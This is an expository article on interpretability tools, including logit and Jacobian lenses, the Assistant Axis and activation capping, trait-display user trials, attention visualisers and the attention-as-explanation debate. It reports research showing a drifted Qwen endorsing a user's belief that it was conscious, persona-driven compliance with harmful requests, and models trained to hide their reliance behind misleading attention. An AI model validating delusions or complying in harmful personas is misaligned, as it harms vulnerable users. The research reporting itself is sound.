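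An axis chosen for its meaning is labelled before any data are plotted on it, whereas researchers have to interpret the axes of the PCA paths through layers and chains of reasoning afterwards. The label can still be wrong, so it needs testing as much as a PCA plot does.

### The logit lens

The easiest directions to label are the rows of the model's last matrix, because each row belongs to one token in the vocabulary. The model applies this matrix only to the final state of the residual stream, but in 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied it to states from earlier layers. This method, called the logit lens (a logit is a token's score before softmax), shows which token would score highest if the remaining layers added nothing.

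The usual display is a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell contains the top-scoring word for the activation at that point, so a reader can follow one column up through the layers.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, uses the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" with Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. To continue sensibly, the model has to connect webs to a spider and a spider to eight legs. At layer 15 and for some layers above it, the logit lens gives only generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

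The early layers may well represent a spider in a form that the last matrix can't decode. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the last matrix mapped the first to "spider" and the second to "legs". Suppose also that a middle layer stored the spider as (0, 1), and later layers added (1, −1). The final state would be (1, 0), which the matrix would correctly decode as "spider". But the logit lens would apply the matrix to the middle layer's (0, 1), and the cell in the grid would show "legs".

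### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. The lens first estimates what the later layers usually do to an activation, then applies the last matrix.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state for a tiny change in one number of the earlier activation. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute

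$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and continue as the model would at the end:

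$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's last matrix and "norm" is its final normalisation. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, this is exactly the logit lens. In the two-dimensional example,

$$J = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad J \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

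so the J-lens reads "spider".

The average matters because the slopes for a single text mix a general tendency to say a word with effects specific to that text. Averaging also changes what the words in the grid mean. Only 128 of the 8,256 pairs of positions in a 128-token text pair a token with itself, so the J-lens gives words that an activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, not necessarily next. On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word at layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spiders" appears about five layers later.

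### Reading the grid

In Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' interactive version of the grid, the reader can hover over a cell to see more of the top words, or pin a word to turn the grid into a heat map of that word's rank at every layer and position. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models, hosts a similar display with ready-made lenses for 36 open models.

In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly while concentrating on citrus fruits. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the top words in some middle layers are "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine", and over a range of layers the top word is "orange". In the last few layers it is "edly", the rest of the word the model is writing. In roughly the first third of the model, the readings are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether that noise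 comes from the model or from the lens. The useful band in Sonnet 4.5 therefore runs from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way up, and even there the researchers could not make sense of some readings.

A list containing "spider" doesn't show that the model uses the word, though it looks convincing to anyone who already knows the puzzle's answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped an activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6. The swap worked less consistently in a larger test, which swapped concepts such as France and China before questions about capitals, languages and continents. According to *J-Space*, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

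They also compared lenses on six sets of prompts that each require an intermediate word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found this word most often on all six sets. On two-step puzzles like the spider one, it had a modest lead over the logit lens, which the researchers still describe as very useful in practice.

### The test on GPT-2

An outside tester who tried both lenses on GPT-2 got very different results. On 60 prompts, the tester checked how highly each lens ranked the word that the model predicted next. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium model, with a near tie at the other layer. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens typically ranked that word in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it within the top 43.

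I have seen no direct reply, but the original paper's appendix answers most of this.

It reports the same comparison for Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens also came last. The tuned lens did best. It learns a separate correction for each layer and is trained to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that success at this task is a drawback in a tool for finding intermediate steps. On a puzzle that leads through Mars to the answer "red", the tuned lens gives "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the layers onwards and moves "Mars" down its ranking.

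The tester also found that the J-lens did worse at predicting the words one to five positions ahead. This result is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens formula averages over effects on later positions. Still, those exact words depend heavily on text the model has yet to write, and many of them are commas or words like "the". Neither test looked for unspoken words like "spider", and the smallest GPT-2 may be unable to solve puzzles that depend on them. The GPT-2 results are good evidence against using the J-lens to predict text, but they don't show whether it finds intermediate concepts in small models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't know how their findings depend on model size.

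The tester's attempts to improve the J-lens also showed how much preparation matters. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,320 to 408. Ning and colleagues found that GPT-2's first-position vectors are very long, which probably distorts the average. In another attempt, the tester kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each matrix, and the J-lens then scored best at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it gave only nine different top words, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common words are often right, so a lens can score well without using any information from the activation.

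### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracks a model's activations along a single direction through a whole conversation, whereas a grid of words uses tens of thousands of labelled directions at once. Developers train chatbots to play a helpful character, usually called the Assistant, and the axis is meant to show how far a model has moved away from that character.

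To build the axis, the researchers first listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five prompts for each with the help of Claude. Under every prompt they asked the model the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged the answers, and the researchers discarded those that did not play the part. They then averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers to get one vector per role. Answers from the model as its ordinary self gave the Assistant's vector. The axis is the difference between that vector and the mean of the $n$ role vectors:

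$$a = \mu_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\mu_r$$

Lu and colleagues computed the axis for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The idea came from running PCA on the role vectors. The first component had reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, with the Assistant close to the consultants' end. At the middle layer, the cosine between this component and the axis was above 0.71 in all three models, so the two directions were within 45 degrees of each other. Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis by subtraction for other models because their first component may not separate the Assistant from other roles.

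The chart has the turns of the conversation along the bottom and the position on the axis up the side. Each dot is one reply, averaged over its tokens, and a line joins the dots. For their main charts, the researchers had other models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The lines for coding and writing help stayed near the Assistant end, but those for therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI fell much lower in all three models.

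The researchers' analysis suggests that the position of each reply depends largely on the user's latest message, rather than on a gradual slide that sustains itself, as the word "drift" implies. The content of that message predicted the reply's position well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). In one conversation, a user told Qwen to act as a broker of illegal stock tips, and the line started far from the Assistant end. It climbed back when the user asked for ordinary explanations of investing. A falling line may therefore show mainly that the user's messages are getting more personal or more philosophical.

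Some low points on the axis still coincide with alarming replies. In another conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen's activations were low on the axis by then, and it told the user "You're not losing touch with reality" and praised them as a pioneer.

To see whether position predicts harm more generally, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an innocent question, then followed with a harmful request. They used 2,750 openings and 440 requests. The lower the first reply was on the axis, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm. At the other end, the role made a large difference. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, so the chart doesn't distinguish them, but the demon gave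 more harmful answers.

The causal test was to stop the model from moving too far. If $v$ is the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ is a floor, the researchers replaced each activation by

$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

A floor of 5 raises an activation from 3 to 5 along $v$ and leaves one at 7 unchanged. Applying the floor at several layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that impose a bad persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose from many settings partly by their results on these prompts, so the figure may slightly overstate the effect. When they replayed the conversation about consciousness with the floor in place, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's beliefs.

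In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced a demonstration on Neuronpedia where anyone can compare the ordinary Llama with the restricted one. They invite people to try to break the restriction and warn that it can be broken.

### A first trial with ordinary users

Lu and colleagues' charts are for researchers. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn at the MIT Media Lab have tested whether such displays help people without technical training.

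Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built eight trait directions in Llama 3.2 3B for the first trial in *Neural Transparency*. They computed the empathy direction, for example, by subtracting the average activation in cold, detached answers from the average in compassionate ones. The display is a sunburst, a ring of wedges around a picture of the chatbot. Each wedge stands for one end of a trait, such as "honest" or "sycophantic" (inclined to flatter), and a longer wedge means a higher score.

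Eighty people recruited online wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support, predicted its traits and then talked to it for up to ten minutes. Forty-two saw the sunburst before the conversation, and the rest saw only a list of traits. The researchers could not analyse one of the 16 trait labels, "toxic", because its score was always zero. People's predictions differed significantly from the activation scores on 11 of the other 15. They expected their chatbots to be more honest, encouraging and funny than the scores indicated, and less serious and less sycophantic.

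This is weaker evidence of misjudgement than it sounds. People's predictions correlated positively with the scores on all 15 labels (0.68 for empathy), so they had a fair idea which instructions would produce more of a trait. They mostly got the level wrong, which depends on how Karny and colleagues converted ratings and scores to a common scale. The researchers accept that the conversion may have made the predictions look too extreme.

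People who saw the sunburst wrote about as many versions of their instructions as those who didn't (1.64 on average, against 1.58), and their finished chatbots had similar traits. They were also no more confident that they could foresee unwanted behaviour. But they rated the display's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, and afterwards they trusted their chatbot more than the others did (5.60 against 5.13).

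Karny and colleagues conclude that the display raised trust, but the increase in trust over the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups. The trust result was also the only significant one of ten questionnaire comparisons (p = 0.042). Ten independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about 40 per cent of the time. If the effect is real, it isn't obviously good, because people trusted the chatbot more without understanding it any better.

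### A second trial over several turns

The second trial, from May 2026, is larger and better designed. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and six traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness. All 246 participants talked to one chatbot for ten minutes without any display, so that the researchers could measure how well each person judged it unaided. They then talked to a second chatbot under one of three conditions:

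- 81 people saw only a list of the traits.
- 85 saw a sunburst based on the chatbot's instructions, which stayed the same throughout.
- 80 saw a sunburst that changed after every message, together with a drift panel.

The drift panel shows one trait at a time. Each turn is a dot between the trait's two extremes, lines join the dots, and new turns appear at the bottom. After each message, the interface switches the panel to the trait that changed most and highlights the message.

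Participants rated the six traits before and after each conversation. The researchers put ratings and activation scores on a scale from −1 to 1 and measured the error as

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_i - \text{score}_i)^2}$$

Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so someone who is off by 0.2 on five traits and by 1.4 on the sixth has an error of 0.6. Without a display, the average error was about 0.6 to 0.7, and slightly higher after the conversation than before it.

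The table gives the effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Negative values mean smaller errors.

| Rating and score compared | Either display against none | Changing display against fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, with the starting score | −0.49 | Same sunburst at this stage |
| After the chat, with the starting score | −0.34 | No significant difference |
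| After the chat, with the final score | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| After the chat, with the average score (main measure) | −0.36 | −0.32 |

An effect of 0.36 is modest, and means that about 64 per cent of the people with a display did better than the average person without one. On the main measure, the display helped mainly with a role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more than an ordinary assistant's. The effect in the first row is the largest but the least interesting, because participants could see the starting scores while making the rating.

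That problem also affects the main result, because Karny and colleagues judged accuracy against the same activation scores that the display showed. They reply that people had to combine the scores from a whole conversation and could not just copy one. That is a fair point, but the result shows only that people can read and remember the display, not that they understood the chatbot's behaviour better.

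One participant asked a role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and ignored the display because they could "read how the AI responded". They gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, but its empathy score had been negative at every turn, so this counted as the largest possible miss on that trait. Yet Karny and colleagues describe the replies as supportive on the surface. The participant may have been fooled by a friendly tone, or the score may have been wrong.

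The researchers tested the scores by writing instructions that asked for a trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores followed the requested level closely, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90 for every trait. But messages designed to make the ordinary assistant more sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06, while messages designed to bring out empathy raised its empathy score by 0.66. The display may therefore respond least to one of the traits users most need to notice. Having independent people rate the chatbot's replies would be a better check on the scores.

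Karny and colleagues also report that the displays restrained overconfidence. Over the study, people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while people with one did not. The claim needs a direct comparison of the two groups, because a significant rise in one and none in the other does not establish that they differ.

### What the labels leave out

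After a short explanation, members of the public could use a sunburst to track six labelled directions in a model's activations, which would be unlikely with a plot of six principal components. But the display shows only what someone chose to label, so it can miss information the model uses, such as the character count from the previous section. When the researchers told Claude to count the characters in each line silently, "forty" appeared in the J-lens at the end of a 40-character line. When it was instead continuing text of fixed width, Claude used the line's length to place the break without relying on the J-lens directions. A word grid would not show the helix that the averages form in that case.

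These displays leave out much of the activation. In Sonnet 4.5, the 25 or so word directions active at a typical point account for at most 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. In the persona work, all the principal components of the role vectors together account for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in ordinary replies, and the chart shows just one direction. A small share of the variance can still strongly affect the output, as the swaps demonstrate, but a blank or steady display is poor evidence that nothing is happening.

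A concept can be hard to recognise even when it has a label. The J-lens has one direction per token, so on a transcript about blackmail the closest label it gives is "black". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built an extension with directions for about 12,700 whole words, including "blackmail", but someone still has to choose the words in advance. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" in one cell could belong to a single thought or to three.

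PCA has the opposite strengths, so the two methods can complement each other. Lu and colleagues used PCA to find a pattern among hundreds of roles, named it, and tested the name by steering the model. To look for what the labels missed, a researcher can subtract each activation's components along the labelled directions and run PCA on the remainder. If the remainder still separates angels from demons, the chart needs another axis to show that difference.

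## Drawing attention between words: BertViz and AttentionViz

A chart of labelled directions shows what one activation contains, but not which words its contents came from. All these language models are transformers, in which information passes between tokens only through attention. Researchers have therefore also drawn the attention weights as a graph, with words as nodes and weights as links. These graphs are older than most of the methods described so far. Llion Jones built a tool in 2017 for drawing them, and BertViz (2019) and AttentionViz (2023) extended the idea to more heads and more text.

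### The three views of BertViz

Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, demonstrated BertViz on GPT-2 and on BERT, a Google model from 2018 in which tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The tool has three views:

| View | Layout | What the marks encode |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | The same words in two columns, with attending words on the left | Each line links a pair of words, its colour gives the head and its weight gives the attention |
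| Model | A grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head | Each cell holds a small line drawing of one head's pattern |
| Neuron | One chosen word on the left, the others on the right, and the calculation between them | Coloured cells give the numbers in the query, the keys and their products, followed by the dot products and the final weights |

The model view helps users find heads worth a closer look. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, so every input produces 384 attention patterns. When the input is a pair of sentences, heads that link one sentence to the other produce a cross-hatch that is easy to spot among the thumbnails.

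Vig used the head view to look for gender bias in GPT-2. Given the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the model wrote a continuation that implied "She" was the nurse. When "He" replaced "She", the continuation implied "He" was the doctor. In one head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse" and "He" attends more to "doctor". This head is a plausible source of the bias, but Vig did not switch it off to see whether the continuations changed.

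The neuron view shows how an attention pattern arises. In one GPT-2 head, attention decreases steadily with distance. The query vectors are almost identical for every word except the first, so the decrease hardly depends on the text. A few of the numbers in each vector seem to produce most of the decrease. Vig suggested that changing those numbers could control how far back the head attends, but left testing this to future work.

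### From a table of weights to a tangle of lines

A head in a model like GPT-2 might produce these invented weights for the sentence "The dog slept because it ate", with one token per word. Each row shows how much one word draws on itself and on the words before it.

| | The | dog | slept | because | it | ate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.00 | | | | | |
| **dog** | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | | |
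| **slept** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | | | |
| **because** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| **it** | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| **ate** | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

A line drawing of this table has two columns of six words with 21 lines between them. The line from "it" to "dog" is one of the heaviest, so a reader quickly sees that the pronoun attends to its noun. Dropping every weight below 0.25 leaves a tidier drawing of 10 lines but hides 35 per cent of the attention weight from "ate".

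A text of $n$ tokens needs $n(n+1)/2$ lines, or 5,050 for 100 tokens. A line from row $i$ on the left to row $j$ on the right crosses the middle of the picture at height $(i+j)/2$. With 100 tokens there are only 199 such heights, so an average of about 25 lines cross at each one, too many to follow any single line from end to end. A heat map avoids this problem because each weight has its own cell.

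Selecting a single word helps, since it leaves at most 100 lines, but Vig warns in the documentation that BertViz works best with shorter sentences and may fail on very long texts. In *AttentionViz* (2023), Yeh, Chen and colleagues tried drawing every attention weight between the parts of an image and often got "overcrowded, inscrutable results". When they overlay lines on their maps, they keep only the two strongest for each token.

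### A joint map of queries and keys

The main view of AttentionViz uses scatterplots instead of lines. Yeh and colleagues ran 200 sentences through a model and took the query and key of every token in one head, about 10,000 vectors of 64 numbers each. They projected them onto one scatterplot using t-SNE, UMAP or PCA, with queries in green and keys in pink. Ideally, each query lies close to the keys it attends to. A grid of these plots covers all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 or the standard BERT.

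However, attention depends on the dot product of a query $q$ and a key $k$, whereas a map shows distance. The two are related by

$$\lVert q-k\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot k$$

If the vectors' squared lengths hardly vary, a smaller distance means a larger dot product. Otherwise, the key nearest a query on the map may not get the most attention. Suppose a query is (2, 0) and its two keys are (2, 0) and (5, 0). The first key lies on the query and has a dot product of 4. The second lies 3 away but has a dot product of 10, so it gets about 99 per cent of the attention.

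Yeh and colleagues reduce the problem with two adjustments that leave the attention weights as they were. One adds the same vector $v$ to every key:

$$q\cdot(k_j+v) = q\cdot k_j + q\cdot v$$

For a given query, the extra term $q\cdot v$ is the same for every key, and adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. The researchers choose $v$ so that the average key equals the average query, which brings the separate clouds of query and key points together.

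The other adjustment multiplies every query by a number $c$ and divides every key by it. The dot products stay the same because $(cq)\cdot(k/c) = q\cdot k$. For each head, the researchers pick the $c$ that makes distance match the dot product best, with extra weight on close pairs. Scaling matters more for GPT-2 than for BERT because GPT-2's queries are shorter than its keys by 4.59 on average, while BERT's are longer by 0.41. Without scaling, some GPT-2 heads appear as a tight cluster of queries surrounded by widely spread keys. Scaling cannot correct for differences in length between keys.

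Yeh and colleagues checked the match by computing the rank correlation between distance and dot product, which would be −1 if closer pairs always had larger dot products. They used cosine distance because straight-line distance generally did worse. The average correlation was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2. For ViT, a model that cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens, it was −0.884 with patches of 16 by 16 pixels and −0.873 with 32 by 32.

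These correlations are strong, but they appear to describe the 64-number vectors, and t-SNE or UMAP then distorts the distances further. The map also mixes 200 sentences, although the model never attends between sentences. In GPT-2, a key can lie beside a query and get no attention because its word comes after the query's in the sentence.

### What the maps showed

In BERT's third layer, the query and key points of several heads form spirals. Yeh and colleagues coloured one spiral by word position and found that position rises from the outside to the inside. The line drawing for single sentences showed that this happens because each word attends to the next one. Heads whose points form small clumps also follow position. Where queries and keys overlap heavily, words attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word.

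The spirals alone are weak evidence about what a head does. Yeh and colleagues link them to the position vectors that the model adds to its input, and GPT-2's position vectors form a helix before any attention takes place. A spiral therefore shows that position information has reached the queries and keys, but only the line drawings showed which word attends to which. Some experts who saw the spirals proposed removing the position vectors to see how much of the shape would remain.

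In GPT-2, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, especially in the later layers. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) connects this to the rule that tokens can attend only backwards, which favours early positions even when their words are irrelevant. AttentionViz lets the user hide the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to one. Rescaling can reveal a faint pattern but also exaggerates it. If the first token receives 0.90 of the attention, a weight of 0.05 on another token appears as 0.50.

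For ViT, the researchers made test images with known properties. One head grouped grey patches by brightness, another grouped coloured patches by hue, and a third grouped striped patches by the spacing and angle of the stripes. With ordinary images, four heads in layers 1 and 2 attended to the neighbouring patch on the left, right, top or bottom, and heads in layers 3 and 4 attended along whole rows or columns. In one early head, each patch seemed to attend only to itself. The researchers checked the model's parameters and found that this head's query and key matrices were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94. This finding is the best supported of these because the check doesn't depend on the projection.

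Seven people gave feedback on AttentionViz. Five machine-learning researchers described their needs before Yeh and colleagues built it, and two of them and two new participants later tried it. Several thought the grid of all the heads was the most valuable part. One worried that so many heads and features might be overwhelming, and another asked about the spirals, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The interviews collected opinions after a demonstration and didn't measure whether people read attention more accurately with the tool.

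Neither the maps nor BertViz's lines include the value vectors, so they show where a head reads but not what it copies. (HeadVis, a more recent tool, examines one head across a whole dataset.)

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Another weakness of drawing a single layer is that, by the second layer, the vector at the position of "dog" already contains information from other words, so a line to "dog" doesn't represent attention to that word alone. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) dealt with this by joining all the layers into one graph and tracing the attention weights back to the input words.

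They average the heads in each layer and allow for the residual stream. If $W$ is the table of attention weights and $I$ is the identity matrix, the adjusted weights are

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

so half the weight always stays at the token's own position.

Consider the words "Anna said she" in a two-layer model that attends only backwards. In layer 1, "said" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Anna" and 0.2 to itself, while "she" gives 0.6 to "said" and 0.4 to itself. In layer 2, "she" gives 0.8 to "said" and 0.2 to itself. "She" never attends to "Anna" directly. The adjustment changes the weights as follows:

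| Layer and word | To "Anna" | To "said" | To "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "said" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "she" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Layer 2, "she" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path between two words and adds up the products, which is equivalent to multiplying the layers' matrices. The only path from "she" to "Anna" runs through "said", so the total is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Two paths lead to "said", for a total of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42. The path that stays at "she" gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

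Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the most that could flow from "she" at the top to each word at the bottom. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. The result is 0.4 for "Anna", 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for "said" and 0.6 for "she". These values don't sum to one because each is a separate maximum. In larger graphs, paths share pipes, so finding the maximum requires an algorithm.

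Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by blanking it out and seeing how far the probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, these were the average rank correlations with importance:

| Weights used | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
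| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow clearly did better than raw attention in the upper layers. But raw attention in the first layer, where each vector still represents a single word, did almost as well as either method over all six layers. The advantage of rollout and flow also nearly vanished on a larger model trained to classify sentiment. In that model's last layer, all three methods had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.14 with another measure of importance, the gradient of the output with respect to each word.

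Both methods are harder to apply to models like GPT-2. Abnar and Zuidema warn that when tokens can attend only backwards, the results are biased towards the first tokens and need correcting. For example, suppose that in every layer, each token in a three-token text spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. After 12 layers, rollout assigns 94 per cent of the last token's total to the first token. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there.

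*AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted version of rollout on a generative model that handles text and images. On questions from the SQuAD dataset, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect. The paper ruled out attention flow for large language models because it requires too much computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

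The even split between attention and the residual stream is also chosen for convenience. The stream's vectors get longer with depth, so a head may contribute only a small part of the total, and the formula ignores the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets the result as movement through the attention weights, not as a record of how the activations actually changed. Rollout is still used for image models. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer, but notes that it produces the same map whichever class the model predicts.

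*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) defends attention flow by proving that flows within a layer are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's payoff fairly among its players. It also proves that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case. But the payoff being divided is the flow itself, so the proof doesn't connect a word to the model's answer. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) argues that the earlier construction may break one of the fairness rules for Shapley values, and calls the match between flows and Shapley values in its own version trivial. Attribution graphs, which link features instead of words, are meant to measure influence on the answer more directly.

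### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, several research teams tested whether the words with the heaviest lines in an attention graph explain the model's answer, as many people who look at these graphs assume. The teams mostly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. In these experiments, the networks used attention to combine the results.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. They found that neither held consistently. On IMDb film reviews, attention correlated with gradients at about 0.37 and with the effect of deleting each word at about 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Randomly shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the output.

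They then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative review, the model's attention fell mainly on "waste". The search moved it to "was", and the prediction stayed the same. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When a patient had the disease, a few words strongly indicated it, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

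Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted attention weights instead of moving them. In their main model, which usually attended over ten or fewer sentences, deleting the largest weight left the classification unchanged in at least 84 per cent of documents on all four datasets. This may be partly because many documents repeat the same evidence, so they also kept deleting weights until the decision changed. In 10 of 16 models, most documents needed fewer deletions when the weights were ranked by gradient than when they were ranked by size. Ranking by size still usually took fewer deletions than a random order, so they called attention a noisy predictor of importance.

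*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) went further and trained models to put very little attention on words that they still relied on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and adjusted them separately for each text. Finding an alternative set of weights for one text doesn't show that any trained model would produce it. They also pointed out that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960.

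Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. They succeeded, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that sees every word separately. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too. The table shows its F1 scores on two sets of hospital notes and two sets of film reviews (SST and IMDb):

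| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were much more useful than the imitating model's, except on anaemia. They also beat equal weights and the simple network's own weights on all four datasets, though only slightly on SST. This is good evidence that attention picks out informative words, but it doesn't establish that the original model used those words to reach its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their imitating models should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation. They distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which match what the model did.

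The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of imitator for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get attention that differed from the original.

### Newer evidence, from 2025 and 2026

A current language model has hundreds of heads, so much depends on which of them a drawing includes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave each head a coefficient $\theta$ and scored a passage $s$ by

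$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\text{layers } \ell}\;\sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{attention}_{\ell h}(s)$$

They learned the coefficients by removing random parts of the input, 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, and fitting the scores to the resulting changes in the probability of the model's response. They then tested the method on new examples with three models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

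The learned scores predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that test many removals for every new example. A plain average over the heads did poorly for one model, Phi-3.5-mini. When that model answered a question about an American football player's shortest field goal, one head attended to the distances of the player's three goals, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Attention can therefore help predict the effect of removing text, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed thousands of interventions to learn which heads were informative, and BertViz and AttentionViz don't show this.

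Average attention can still be somewhat informative. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words in any order. The average attention from one hidden word to another correlated at 0.20 to 0.44 with how much revealing the second word changed the model's prediction for the first.

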